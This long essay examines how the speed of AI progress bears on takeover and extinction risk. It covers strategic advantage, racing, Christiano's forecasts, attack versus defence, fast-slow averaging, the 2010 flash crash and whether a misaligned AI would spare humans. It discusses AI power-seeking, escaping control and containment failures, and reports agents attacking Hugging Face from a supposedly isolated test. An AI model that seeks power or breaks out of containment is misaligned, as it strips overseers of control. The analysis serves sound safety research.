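A decisive strategic advantage is enough power to override everyone else. Companies and countries often lead their rivals by a few months without gaining anything like it. If AI progress accelerated enough, a lead of the same length could provide that advantage.

Suppose one developer is three months ahead of another, and each becomes ten times as fast once it reaches a certain level of AI. When the second developer reaches that level, the first has had three months at the higher speed, so it is ahead by 30 months of ordinary progress, though still by three months on the calendar. If progress later slows to its old pace for both, the lead shrinks back to three months of ordinary progress, so the leader has to use its advantage while the acceleration lasts.

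The advantage also has to be one that rivals can't resist. The United States had the world's only atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, but this did not give it control of the world. It had few bombs at first, and its leaders did not try to take control. An AI lead might be broader, since the same systems could improve a country's weapons, factories, spying and diplomacy at once, but someone would still have to turn better software into power over other people.

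Rivals may not stay behind for long either. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract arguments about AI risk from hundreds of podcast interviews. In one interview, the AI researcher Yann LeCun argues that breakthroughs spread through the technology industry too quickly for anyone to gain a lasting decisive advantage. AI breakthroughs have often spread this way. In a hard takeoff, however, they would have to spread within days or weeks to prevent such an advantage, and a developer that expected a decisive lead would have a strong reason to keep its methods secret.

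Theft could spread AI companies' methods even if they don't share them. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports Christiano's claim that very unsophisticated intruders recently gained enough access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems to extract most of both companies' work on algorithms. LeCun may therefore be right that no lead would last. But weak security also makes it harder for any company to slow down or stop for safety, because a thief with its methods could race ahead.

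This route doesn't require a misaligned AI, because an obedient one would serve a ruler or company that wanted to dominate. The likely result is tyranny rather than extinction, since a ruling group has no obvious reason to exterminate its own species. Extinction becomes a serious possibility if the winner's AI turns out to be disobedient.

### Racing to deploy, and striking first

Competition can lead people to use AI before its safeguards are ready, even when they know the danger. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports Christiano's point that refusing to use these systems is also risky when other people, companies and countries are using them. For example, an army that keeps human commanders in charge of every decision may lose to one that hands some decisions to AI.

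The faster AI progresses, the further a developer falls behind by pausing for safety tests. A three-month pause means missing three months of ordinary progress at the normal pace, but 30 months' worth when everyone is moving ten times as fast. Developers are therefore under the most pressure to skip tests when each new system differs most from the last. Christiano estimates that securing AI laboratories against theft would take at least several months and possibly six to twelve, which might be most of a hard takeoff.

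An AI need not have goals of its own to cause harm. Sienicki and Sienicki note that misuse can begin with a system that works exactly as its makers intended, for example when someone asks it to help design a weapon. Organisations can also give a system control of something vital without anyone being clearly responsible for it. A hard takeoff leaves people less time to restrict access after the first accident, though these dangers exist in a slow takeoff too.

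The pressure to race may be weaker than competitors believe. thezvi thinks people worry far too much about rivals simply catching up with leading laboratories that pause, and considers theft the more serious problem. Companies also depend on public consent. Cunningham and colleagues cite at least 20 American data-centre projects that failed in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition.

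A state that expects to lose the race could attack before its rival becomes too strong. Let *q* be the chance that the rival's lead will become permanent, *L* the loss if it does, and *C* the cost of a war. Attacking looks worthwhile to a government that thinks only of its own interests if

*q* × *L* > *C*

If permanent subjection seems ten times as bad as war, the government attacks when *q* is above 10 percent. In a slow takeoff, its advisers might put *q* at 5 percent, because the government would have many years to catch up or agree on limits. If they think the rival will be unbeatable in six months, they might put it at 50 percent. The rival might promise never to use its advantage, but nobody could enforce that promise once the rival was strong enough to break it.

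This kind of attack could happen without a misaligned AI, and even if the government's fear were mistaken. The danger probably doesn't keep rising as takeoff gets faster. A takeoff of a few days might be over before any other state noticed, while one lasting a year or two would give other states time to become alarmed but not enough time to agree on a treaty. A government with an incentive to attack may still doubt that an attack would work, particularly if the rival has nuclear weapons or has spread its computers across many sites.

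### Christiano's forecast

In three Hinton Lectures in Toronto, from 9 to 11 November 2026, Christiano argued that AI poses a near-term danger. He had joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September but spoke only for himself. In the text he published with Wiblin, he sees a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. By a takeover he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals decide what happens on Earth, and that anyone trying to stop them, including the US president, would be as powerless as one person trying to stop the US military.

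BetaKit reports that he thinks that if progress continues as it has since 2018, the world could have billions of AI systems in four more years that outperform the best people at everything and think far faster. He sees no evidence of a slowdown within that time. Automated AI research could bring the same change much sooner. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that he now puts the chance of a sustained acceleration at about two-thirds, up from a half two months earlier, though he calls the data weak.

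His risk estimates depend on what people do. If developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could, he thinks the chance of a takeover would be "something like a coin flip". He hopes the actual risk is much lower, but considers it exceptionally high even with realistic policies. In September he had put the risk at 4 percent over one year and 15 percent over three. On a podcast published on 16 November, he said the risk over the next year was closer to 10 percent than to 1. He gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year unless the industry slows down.

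The November figures suggest how dangerous he thinks superintelligence would be. If the whole 10 percent chance of a takeover came from the one-third of cases in which superintelligence arrives, the chance in those cases would be about 30 percent. This is a rough estimate, because the one-third figure is based on his assumption that nobody slows down, while he allowed for some precautions in the 10 percent.

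Christiano says that any figure is a subjective opinion and that there is no set of comparable past events to consult. He doesn't derive any of these numbers from a model. His one-year estimate more than doubled in ten weeks, partly because of new evidence that he also described in the lectures, so the exact value deserves little weight.

One piece of evidence is a Center for AI Safety benchmark of freelance jobs that take a person about ten hours. According to Infobae, Christiano said AI had completed fewer than 2 percent of them acceptably a year earlier and now completes about 40 percent. He also said AI had advanced mathematics more in October than people had in the previous decade, and asked what would happen if machine learning advanced as quickly. He grants that machine learning is messier and depends more on computing power. Mathematics is also unusually easy for a computer to check,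 so AI's success there may be a worse guide to the rest of research than its success in any other field.

He also relies on METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled, but most of the evidence for this isn't public. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's own reservations. The benchmark index covers tasks that are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Growth from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison. METR adds that its figure could also be too low if AI automates more of the research.

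AI Impacts doubts that AI will speed up progress in general much more than other technologies have. Christiano's evidence somewhat weakens this doubt for AI research and mathematics, but it has little bearing on new weapons or factories, which still depend on slow physical tests and construction.

He combines several of the routes, arguing that reward-based training produces AI that seeks power, rapid research makes it powerful before safety methods are ready, and weak security makes it hard to stop. If any of these claims is wrong, his estimate should fall considerably. It would fall furthest if training did not produce power-seeking AI, because a fast takeoff by obedient AI would bring different dangers.

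### Would AI strengthen the defence too?

Christiano thinks AI might gain its advantage through hacking, political manipulation, control of robots and drones, or new weapons. But people would have better tools than today's to face these threats, because AI could also help them detect dangers and respond faster, as AI Impacts notes.

LeCun makes a similar argument. He expects each person to have an AI assistant at least as clever as any AI trying to manipulate them. The assistant would block the attempt much as a spam filter blocks junk mail. He argues that new technologies have generally led to countermeasures, in a continuing contest that no single move decides. Koçak and colleagues compare him with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who replies in effect that people recover from cybersecurity failures but would get no second chance after an existential one. The two agree about the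 present state of AI and how bad extinction would be, but disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from its failures.

The contest has gone furthest in cybersecurity. In a May 2026 blog post reprinted in DebateUS's *AI Daily*, Tobias Adrian and colleagues at the International Monetary Fund find that AI is changing how the financial system handles software vulnerabilities and responds to incidents. They also warn that AI makes attacks more dangerous when attackers' abilities outpace the defences, and that extreme losses could disrupt broader markets. The post doesn't measure which side gains more. In one recent case, researchers used Claude to reach OpenAI's internal code. The same search for flaws would help a company repair them or a thief exploit them.

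Finding a software flaw is only part of defending against it. Suppose that once people learn of a flaw, attackers need 60 days to build an attack, while defenders need 10 days to write a repair and 30 to install it everywhere. The defenders finish 20 days before the attackers. Now suppose AI makes both sides' programming ten times as fast, but installation still takes 30 days because hospitals and power stations can't switch off their computers at short notice. The attackers now need 6 days and the defenders 31, which leaves some computers exposed for up to 25 days, even though AI sped up both sides' programming equally.

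Defenders have advantages too. They can see their own code, and a developer can give them a new model before anyone else gets it, so they might repair most flaws before an attacker finds them. In a soft takeoff, a head start of three months could be enough. In a hard one, attackers might soon have a much stronger model, which would find flaws that the defenders' model had missed. A head start also wouldn't help against an AI that escapes control while still inside the company that built it.

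The case for defence is therefore strongest for software that updates itself and for threats that AI can recognise reliably. It is weaker where protection requires vaccines, new equipment or the agreement of many people. Switching off a dangerous system may require such agreement, and Christiano expects that AI could disrupt attempts to reach it. Defenders also need AI they can trust. If misalignment is common among advanced systems, the assistant guarding a person might have the same fault as the attacker. Whether AI favours attack or defence overall is still unclear, and the answer may differ between software and biology.

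### From takeover to extinction

Even a successful takeover might not kill everyone. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people live in many places and in different circumstances, so a war, a financial collapse or a communications failure would normally leave survivors who could adapt. Anyone who argues that a takeover would cause extinction has to explain why intervention, adaptation and recovery would all fail.

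An example with invented numbers shows how speed could matter in such a chain. Suppose a soft takeoff has a 20 percent chance of producing a dangerous fault that nobody corrects, an AI with that fault has a 20 percent chance of gaining control, and control leads to extinction half the time. The chance of extinction is then 2 percent. If a hard takeoff raises the first two chances to 60 and 50 percent, the chance of extinction is 15 percent. The third chance stays the same because once people have lost control, it may matter little how quickly they lost it.

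AI Impacts' remaining counterargument is that anyone predicting an event as rare as the destruction of humanity should bear a high burden of proof. This is a fair demand of anyone who puts the chance at 15 percent. The claim that a hard takeoff is more dangerous than a soft one needs less evidence, since it could be true even if both risks were tiny. But a government deciding how much to give up for a slower takeoff also needs to know how large the risk is, and there is not yet a good answer to the objection against such estimates.

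Christiano thinks many people would probably die during a takeover, or soon afterwards if the survivors could not keep their environment habitable, but he does not predict extinction. The survivors' chances would depend on how much energy, land and material the AI used, and where it used them.

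## Could a fast system keep its fast activity from harming slower beings?

Fast activity can go on next to something slow without disturbing it. The air molecules in a balloon move at hundreds of metres a second, yet the rubber stays still. Roughly 3 × 10²³ of them hit each square centimetre every second, so many that their pushes add up to an almost steady pressure. Even over a thousandth of a second, the number of hits varies by less than one part in a billion. If a fast AI affected people only as the air affects the rubber, they could live beside it however quickly it thought.

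The steady pressure still matters, though, because the rubber responds to the molecules' average effect, and that average can change. If the air warms from 20 to 50°C, the molecules move only about 5 percent faster, but the balloon swells by about a tenth.

### Rooms, walls and averages

*Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems* (Ando and Simon, 1961) works out when a system separates in this way. It studies "nearly decomposable" systems, whose parts have strong internal links and only weak links to one another. *The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) illustrates the idea with a building that loses no heat to the outside. The walls between its rooms insulate well, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles.

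Suppose every cubicle starts at a different temperature. After several hours, the cubicles within each room are at almost the same temperature, but the rooms still differ. After several days, the whole building is nearly uniform. Once each room has evened out, one temperature reading per room is enough to predict what happens next.

Simon concludes that each part behaves almost independently of the others over short periods, and that over long periods it affects them only through some total or average, so it no longer matters which cubicle was hot. If AI fitted this description, people would not need to follow its individual thoughts, only its overall effect on them.

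But the walls in Simon's building only slow the spread of heat, so a heater left running in one room eventually makes every room unbearably hot. Similarly, weak links between a fast system and slower beings protect the slower beings only while the fast system's total output stays small.

Mathematicians have a more general result for systems with fast and slow parts, called the averaging principle. Röckner and Xie explain the intuition in *Averaging principle and normal deviations for multiscale stochastic systems* (2020). The slow part hardly moves while the fast part fluctuates. By the time the slow part has moved noticeably, the fast part has almost settled into its usual pattern, so we can predict the slow part by replacing the fast part with its average.

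A simple example shows what speed does. Suppose a machine pushes an object back and forth, so that the object's velocity at time *t* is *a* + *b* cos(ω*t*). Here *a* is the average velocity, *b* is the strength of the back-and-forth motion, and ω is how quickly it alternates. The object's position is then

*y* = *at* + (*b*/ω) sin(ω*t*)

If *b* is one metre a second, the object swings 16 centimetres to either side when the push alternates once a second, but only 0.16 millimetres when it alternates a thousand times a second. The term *at* doesn't depend on ω, so an average velocity of one millimetre a second carries the object 86 metres in a day at either frequency.

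Random fluctuations also shrink as the gap in speed widens, but more slowly. In the standard case that Röckner and Xie describe, a gap 100 times as wide makes the typical deviation ten times smaller. Some deviation always remains because no real gap is infinite. *A large deviation principle for Markovian slow-fast systems* (2020) shows that large deviations become exponentially rarer as the gap widens. However, *Large Deviations in Fast-Slow Systems* (2015) points out that even these become likely over a long enough time.

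In these cases more speed makes the slower party safer, contrary to the argument from speed. That argument does apply to a government, which falls behind when the conditions it has to adapt to change too quickly. The air molecules in a balloon also move very quickly, but their average effect on the rubber stays the same, so the rubber doesn't have to adjust. Fast activity is therefore dangerous to a slower party mainly when it changes the average conditions that party faces, or when a single fast event can do serious harm by itself.

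### What the fast part has to be like

Averaging would protect people from a fast AI only if the AI's activity settled into a bounded pattern, its links to people were few and weak, and the amount it took from or released into the shared world did not keep growing. A takeoff makes all of these conditions harder to meet.

The air in a balloon settles into one pattern of behavior, but some fast systems have several they could settle into. *On the study of slow-fast dynamics* (2023) covers such systems, where the average of the fast activity can depend on where the fast part started. The average can also jump. *Stochastic Climate Theory* (2016) notes that a gradual change in the slow part can push the fast part into a different pattern, and the usual equations may then no longer give a single answer.

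A trading program, for example, might buy and sell in equal amounts on ordinary days but stop buying and keep selling once prices fall past a certain level. Someone who averaged its behaviour over a hundred calm days could not predict this change.

Developers can get closer to a settled pattern of behaviour by leaving a model unchanged while people use it, so that its past behaviour is some evidence of its future behaviour. During a takeoff, developers or their AI systems keep replacing the model with a more capable one, so last month's average behaviour describes a model that nobody is running any more.

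The links between parts of society are a problem too. Simon thought human societies were nearly decomposable partly because a person can hold only one conversation at a time, and nobody can be a friend to thousands of people. An AI that talks to thousands of people at once has no such limit. If the same model advised banks, hospitals and ministries, one part of society would have strong links to almost all the others. Simon had to make an exception for a similar case in the economy, consumption, which has strong links to most industries.

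A narrow link can also have a large effect. Heat that leaks through a wall warms the far side in proportion to how much gets through, but the effect of a message has little to do with its length. A few words can persuade an army to fire weapons it already has. Limiting an AI to one page of output a day would therefore restrict its influence much less reliably than a wall restricts heat.

Developers also have a reason to add links, because an AI that can't affect anything is useless. And they may be wrong about which links exist, as in July 2026, when OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face from a test that should have been isolated.

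### Fast thoughts and fast actions

In the example of the pushed object, faster pushes did less because each one lasted less time. But many actions have the same effect however quickly they are done. A $1,000 payment transfers $1,000 whether a computer took a second or a microsecond to decide on it.

Suppose a system takes *n* actions a second, and each moves something by a distance *e* in a random direction. After *t* seconds, the typical distance from the starting point is

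*e* × √(*nt*)

If each action's effect, *e*, shrinks in proportion to the action's duration, the total disturbance falls as the number of actions, *n*, rises. If *e* stays the same, the disturbance grows with speed. It grows even faster if all the actions push in the same direction, because none of their effects cancel out.

| Type of activity | Disturbance at 100 times the speed | Disturbance at a million times the speed |
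|---|---|---|
| Effect shrinks with duration | 1/10 | 1/1,000 |
| Fixed effect, random directions | 10 times | 1,000 times |
| Fixed effect, same direction | 100 times | 1,000,000 times |

The first row describes the balloon. An AI that sends messages, moves money or operates machines belongs in one of the other two rows. If it pursues a goal, it will often belong in the last row, because its actions all serve that goal.

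At the same error rate per decision, a faster system makes rare mistakes sooner. Suppose an AI makes a serious mistake once in every billion decisions, which would be an extraordinarily good record for a person. At one decision a second, its first mistake would come after about 32 years on average. At a million decisions a second, it would come after about 17 minutes. To make that average 32 years again, the faster system would have to make only one serious mistake in every 10¹⁵ decisions.

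If a second program checks the work and catches 99.9 percent of the mistakes, the average wait for an uncaught mistake rises from 17 minutes to nearly 12 days. If a third catches 99.9 percent of those that remain, the wait goes back to 32 years. These figures hold only if the programs fail independently. Two checkers built from the same model may well overlook the same mistakes, in which case the third program adds little.

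The calculation also counts only decisions that affect something outside the system. An AI might take a million steps of reasoning to choose a single action. If it acts once a second, the average wait for a failure is 32 years, even though it thinks as fast as the system that fails within 17 minutes. So we can greatly reduce the danger from a fast system by restricting how often it acts, without slowing its thinking.

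### A footprint that keeps doubling

Thinking takes energy, and a computer turns nearly all the electricity it uses into heat. Suppose an AI system uses 1 gigawatt (GW), about as much as a large power station produces, and its power use doubles every month.

| Month | Power use | Roughly comparable to |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 GW | One large power station |
| 12 | 4,100 GW | All the electricity the world now generates |
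| 15 | 33,000 GW | Over one and a half times the energy people now use in all forms |
| 21 | 2.1 million GW | The warming effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air |
| 27 | 134 million GW | All the sunlight reaching Earth |

Even if the system never sent anyone a message, people would be in serious trouble well before month 27. The row for month 21 assumes an energy source such as nuclear fusion, which adds heat to the planet. Solar panels would add much less heat, but they would take up land and light that crops need.

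Nobody could build power stations at anything like this rate today, and construction is one of the main limits on how fast a takeoff could go. But slower growth only postpones the outcome. The 27 doublings take 27 years if power use doubles every year, and 81 years if it doubles every three. A one-time efficiency gain also only causes a delay. If the system needed a thousandth of the power for the same work, but its power use then kept doubling, it would be back at its original level after ten doublings.

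Barriers have the same weakness. Suppose a barrier lets through a fraction ε of some harmful by-product, and people can tolerate as much as the system originally produced. The number of doublings before the leak reaches that amount is

log₂(1/ε)

If a fast system's harmful output keeps doubling, a barrier that lets through a thousandth of it will, after about ten doublings, let through as much as the system produced at the start. A barrier ten times as good delays that point by only three or four more doublings. If the output stayed constant, the better barrier would permanently let through nine-tenths less harm than the first.

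Growth usually stops when a resource runs out, but this does not protect people who need the same resource. Bacteria in a dish stop multiplying when they have eaten all the food, which leaves none for anything else that was living on it. A system could also expand into space, where there is far more energy than on Earth, but it would have to build its first equipment from Earth's resources.

A system can do more thinking without a larger footprint. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so 1 GW would power 50 million of them. A system limited to 1 GW could do about as much thinking as 50 million brains if its hardware became as efficient as a brain. It could also keep improving its methods within that limit. Its footprint would grow only if it or its owners used those improvements to expand.

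### Five seconds on 6 May 2010

People depend on financial markets, where machines already act much faster than people can. *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012) examines sudden jumps in share prices from 2006 to 2011 that ended within a second and a half. It argues that at timescales below roughly one second, the market becomes a system of machines alone. Nobody can step in during an event that short, so any protection has to come from rules people set beforehand.

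In *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025) counted such jumps in 100 heavily traded American stocks, looking for price changes of more than 0.8 percent in a single direction within 1.5 seconds. They found 526 in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021, although 444 of the 2021 jumps came from one airline's shares on one day. Someone saving for retirement would have noticed almost none of them, which is roughly what the averaging principle predicts.

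The flash crash of 2010 was much larger. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash*, quote the official account by the two US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission. At 2:32 p.m. on 6 May, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, whose value follows the S&P 500 index of American shares. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion. The company used a program that aimed to sell 9 percent of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.

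This rule could make a fall worse, because panic also raises trading volume. If volume rises from 100,000 contracts a minute to 200,000, the program's target rises from 9,000 to 18,000, even if the extra trades come from firms passing the same contracts back and forth.

High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts at first. But they and the other short-term intermediaries together never held more than about 6,000, while the program sold about 35,000 in 13 minutes. By 2:45:28 p.m., the remaining buy orders were for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 percent of the number at the start of the day.

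At that moment the exchange's computers paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. This safeguard acts when a chain of automatic orders is about to move the price by more than a set amount, then six index points, or roughly half a percent. During the pause, traders could place, change or cancel orders, but no orders could go through. Trading then resumed with an auction that set a single starting price.

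According to the official account, also quoted by Mother Jones (2010), selling pressure eased and buying interest rose during the pause. Prices steadied as soon as trading resumed, and by 3:08 p.m. the E-mini was almost back to its earlier level.

Five seconds is too short for anyone to work out why a market is collapsing. If the pause helped, it was probably by interrupting automatic orders that were triggering one another and by giving buyers and sellers a moment to find each other. We can't be sure the pause caused the recovery, since buyers might have returned at such low prices anyway. But slides from the SEC (2010) also date the start of the rebound to the pause, and after 13 minutes of falling prices, that timing would be a remarkable coincidence if the pause had no effect.

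The recovery was also possible because American companies were worth about as much at 2:45 p.m. as they had been at 2:30. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an official advisory committee thought the pause had worked well but might be too short if important news had moved the market. After such news, the old price may be wrong. Likewise, pausing an AI system would help most where the system had interrupted something that people could still restore, and much less where it had permanently changed conditions.

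The pause also covered only one market. Many individual shares kept falling after the E-mini had begun to recover. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities took place at prices at least 60 percent away from their 2:40 levels. In *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) describes how traders carried the disruption from one market to others within minutes.

Many who lost money were ordinary investors with stop-loss orders, which are standing instructions to sell if a price falls to a certain level. These orders let the fast market directly affect slow people's savings without anyone checking whether the price made sense. Investors without these orders could have ignored the whole afternoon. Exchanges later cancelled many of the most extreme trades, which was possible only because a trade is an entry in a record.

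High-frequency traders may impose a smaller cost all the time. In a 2014 version of their paper, Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that these traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by trading ahead of everyone else, which moves prices at the expense of all slower traders. This cost corresponds to the average velocity *a* in the example of the pushed object. It's hard to see in any single trade, but it doesn't cancel out over many trades.

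### Speed bumps and batch auctions

Exchanges still use automatic pauses. Databento, a market data company, records several on 9 April 2025, after a tariff announcement. There are also two ways to build a buffer into ordinary trading, so that it is already working when trouble starts.

One method is a speed bump. *To slow, or not to slow?* (Johnson, 2017) describes how US regulators in 2016 allowed an exchange to delay orders by 350 microseconds by sending signals through a 38-mile coil of optical fibre. The aim was to reduce the advantage of the fastest traders. The delay, about a three-thousandth of a second, is too short to help a person intervene, but it can help a slower computer, for instance by giving it time to withdraw an out-of-date price before a faster one takes advantage of it.

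Johnson warned that nobody understood what such delays would do to the market as a whole. He asked whether well-chosen delays might make it more stable, but thought that delays arriving in bunches could set off extreme price movements. In his example, delayed reports of earlier trades arrived in three bunches during half a second of trading in shares of Suncor, an energy company. Programs that relied on these reports apparently reacted to each bunch as if it were a sudden burst of activity, and a few milliseconds later the price changed sharply. Those delays were not deliberate, so the example shows only how speed bumps could do harm. When he wrote, the speed bump was new, and there was no evidence that it made the market more or less stable.

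The other buffer is the batch auction. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2013) proposed that exchanges collect orders for one second and then settle them all at one price, instead of handling them one after another. The version published in 2015 suggests an interval of a tenth of a second.

Prices that ought to move together do so over periods people can follow, but at very high speeds they don't move together at all. This fits the averaging principle well. When one price moves, a related one lags slightly behind, and the fastest trader can profit from the difference before it disappears. Firms therefore keep spending money to become slightly faster than their rivals.

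Batching removes most of that prize. Suppose one trader learns of price changes 100 microseconds before its rivals. If an auction runs every tenth of a second, this lead matters only when the news arrives in the last 100 microseconds before an auction, which happens one time in a thousand. Otherwise, its rivals also get their orders in, and all the traders have to compete on price.

In a letter to the CFTC, Budish and colleagues predict that batching would also make small flash crashes less likely, because more orders would be waiting at any moment. Henrichs and colleagues provide some support for this prediction. They find that ultrafast jumps mostly come from brief shortages of orders, which can arise whether people or machines cancel the orders. If so, slowing the machines down would help only if it increased the amount of trading the market can absorb.

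Of these buffers, only the pause is credited with a recovery, and that was in a single market. All three also rely on a single point of control, which AI in general lacks. Every order for the E-mini has to pass through one exchange, which can hold it back. An AI that writes software, advises governments and controls equipment affects the world through thousands of routes with different owners, and a buffer on one route may protect the others no better than the five-second pause protected individual shares.

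### Containing thought and containing growth

People could contain fast thought quite well. A model that stays the same from day to day, runs on a fixed supply of power and can only send written answers to a few people would come close to meeting all the conditions for averaging, even if it thought ten million times as fast as its readers. They would receive answers as quickly as they could read them, and the centuries of thinking between answers would not affect them.

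A clever system that only answered questions could still do harm, since it might persuade its readers to do something disastrous. The readers would also be the slowest part of the process, so an owner facing competition would be tempted to let the AI act without them.

Fast action is harder to contain, because each action has its full effect however quickly the system chose it. Limiting how often the system may act would help, as would independent checks. These measures are most useful where people can undo a mistake, as the exchanges did by cancelling trades, and offer much less protection where a single action could be irreversible.

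No barrier can contain growth for long, because a footprint that keeps doubling eventually exceeds any fixed safety margin. The only lasting protection is a limit on the growth itself, such as a cap on power, land or hardware. Such a cap would at least be easier to enforce than a limit on thinking, because power stations and data centres take months or years to build and are visible in satellite photographs. People would have time to object while the system was still small, but objecting would help only if they could still stop it or it had its own reason to stay within the limit.

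## Would a fast system have reason to hold back?

If people can no longer stop an AI, it will leave them alone only if its goals or its situation give it a reason to. Its choice may depend on how much it would have to give up. Earth is a tiny part of the Solar System, so an AI would lose very few resources by sparing it, but a fast machine could lose a great deal of time waiting for people to make up their minds.

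### The price in sunlight

An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar panels could leave a gap for the sunlight that reaches Earth, which is about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the total. Yudkowsky compares giving up that light to giving up $77 of businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune.

Keeping people alive without preserving Earth would take even less energy. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need about 800 gigawatts, or around five millionths of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

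An AI might want the Sun's matter as well as its light. *On Eating the Sun* (2025) notes that the Sun holds the vast majority of the mass within four light-years, and that computers need mass and energy. If an AI took the Sun apart, it would have to light Earth some other way. Doing this with nuclear fusion for a billion years would use only about four trillionths of the Sun's mass, but people would depend on a light source that the AI could switch off.

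### The price in waiting

An AI that thinks a million times as fast as people does a million years' worth of thinking in each year that people spend deliberating.

| What the AI waits for | Subjective wait at 100 times human speed | Subjective wait at a million times human speed |
|---|---|---|
| A ten-minute reply | 17 hours | 19 years |
| A one-month delay | 8 years | 83,000 years |
| A law that takes two years | 200 years | 2 million years |

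A fast AI that waits for people to answer loses only what it could otherwise have achieved in that time. It could work on something else, or stop running until the answer arrived. It would also have to wait for physical work. If a factory takes a year to build and people take a month to decide what it should make, consulting them needn't delay anything.

Christiano guessed in a 2023 reply to Nate Soares's post *But why would the AI kill us?* that keeping Earth livable would slow an AI's expansion by more like a month than a year. A month is less than a hundred-billionth of the ten-billion-year life of a star like the Sun. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), similarly estimates that the delay would lose AIs probably well below a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach.

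Delay could matter more to an impatient AI. Suppose it values a result 1 percent less for every thousand subjective years of waiting. At 100 times human speed, a month's delay reduces the result's value by less than 0.01 percent. At a million times human speed, the same delay reduces it by 57 percent. An AI therefore loses more by holding back as the speed gap widens, but only if it is impatient in subjective time. Greenblatt adds that an impatient AI would have less to gain from a takeover that took a while, and might prefer to accept a deal from people.

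### Is a low price enough?

Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, argues that an AI with no concern for people would kill them even for a very small gain. It could take both the Sun's energy and the energy in living things, so it would use living things as fuel whenever they contained more energy than it took to collect them.

Yudkowsky made the same point in 2024 with his comparison to Arnault, who won't send you $77 just because he can easily afford it. One reader objected that Arnault has given about $100 million to charity, over a million times as much. But that generosity doesn't make any particular gift likely, because his whole fortune would pay for only about 2.2 billion gifts of $77, and there are far more things than that he could spend $77 on.

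Christiano thinks an AI would have more reason to care about people than about a random cause, since they created it and it has dealt with them. He also points out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on protecting the environment and on respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. If an AI's preferences are as varied as people's, one of them may well favour human survival, and even a very weak preference could be enough when acting on it costs so little.

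Soares replied that his post was about an AI that is completely indifferent to people. He doesn't expect developers to avoid that indifference easily, because he thinks making an AI care even slightly about people, and keep caring as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as giving it the right goals.

Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree partly about where kindness comes from. Yudkowsky attributes human kindness to a series of accidents, such as our ancestors' need to trade favours and their use of empathy to predict one another. He thinks AI training is very unlikely to repeat them. Christiano answers that if many separate causes each made people a little kinder, similar causes probably act on other kinds of mind too. For example, developers train AI to imitate people and reward it for seeming kind.

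Christiano accepts that AI differs from people in one important way. Evolution shaped people's kindness before they were clever enough to calculate when kindness would benefit them, whereas developers keep training AI as it gets cleverer. He thinks continued training could eventually remove an AI's kindness, but only if being kind made it do worse in training.

They also disagree about what a slightly kind AI would do. Soares thinks it could satisfy people's preferences in many ways that ruin those people, for example by granting wishes before anyone understood the consequences. He thinks it might also replace people with something similar that it liked better. Christiano replies that someone who wants to help other creatures normally tries something else if they object. He doesn't think an AI needs to solve any deep philosophical problem to avoid killing the people it is trying to help.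 The exchange moved Soares somewhat towards thinking that an uncontrolled AI might keep people alive but alter them.

We can write the condition for sparing Earth as

*k* > *c* + *d*

where *k* is the weight the AI gives to people's survival, *c* is the price of sparing them and *d* is the weight of anything else it wants that would destroy them, all as fractions of everything it values. If *c* is a billionth, a *k* of one millionth is a thousand times what is needed. It still isn't enough if the AI also wants to turn Earth into a data centre and gives that a weight of two millionths. Christiano agrees that when the price is this low, tiny preferences in either direction decide the outcome.

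Even if sparing people took only a small share of the Solar System's resources, that wouldn't protect them from an AI with no concern for them. An AI that cared a great deal would spare them even if it took a large share. The size of the Solar System matters only if the AI cares slightly, and the dispute is mostly about how likely that is. Greenblatt thinks there is about an 85 percent chance that an AI that had taken over would have at least a small motivation to keep people alive. A reader who found much of his reasoning sensible put the chance at no more than 10 to 15 percent, and no experiment settles which estimate is closer.

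Greenblatt estimates that a takeover by misaligned AI would lead to human extinction about a quarter of the time and kill about half of all people on average. Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform* (2026), expects it to kill about 89 percent on average. He thinks people would fight an AI whose industry was destroying their environment, and would either defeat it early or give it a reason to exterminate them.

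His objection is weaker if the speed gap is very wide, because resistance takes time to organise. An AI that gained complete control in an afternoon might never face resistance, so it would have less reason to kill people in self-defence. Levin also doubts that an AI would weigh its gains and losses so carefully. He says that when today's systems defy people, they have usually slipped into a delusional or malicious persona. An AI in that state might not spare people even if it would lose little by doing so.

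### Would trade protect people?

An AI might hold back because it could gain from trading with people. Under comparative advantage, two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything, because each can concentrate on what it does relatively well. But *On comparative advantage and AGI* explains that the principle shows which division of work produces the most, and that the resulting wage may be too low to live on. Horses could still pull carts after the car arrived, yet their numbers fell sharply.

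The wider the speed gap, the less an AI has reason to pay a person for her work. Suppose an AI uses a kilowatt of power and can run as many copies of itself as it needs. It has no reason to pay her more energy for an hour's work than it would use to do the work itself, and a faster AI uses less energy at the same power. By comparison, her body uses 360,000 joules in that hour.

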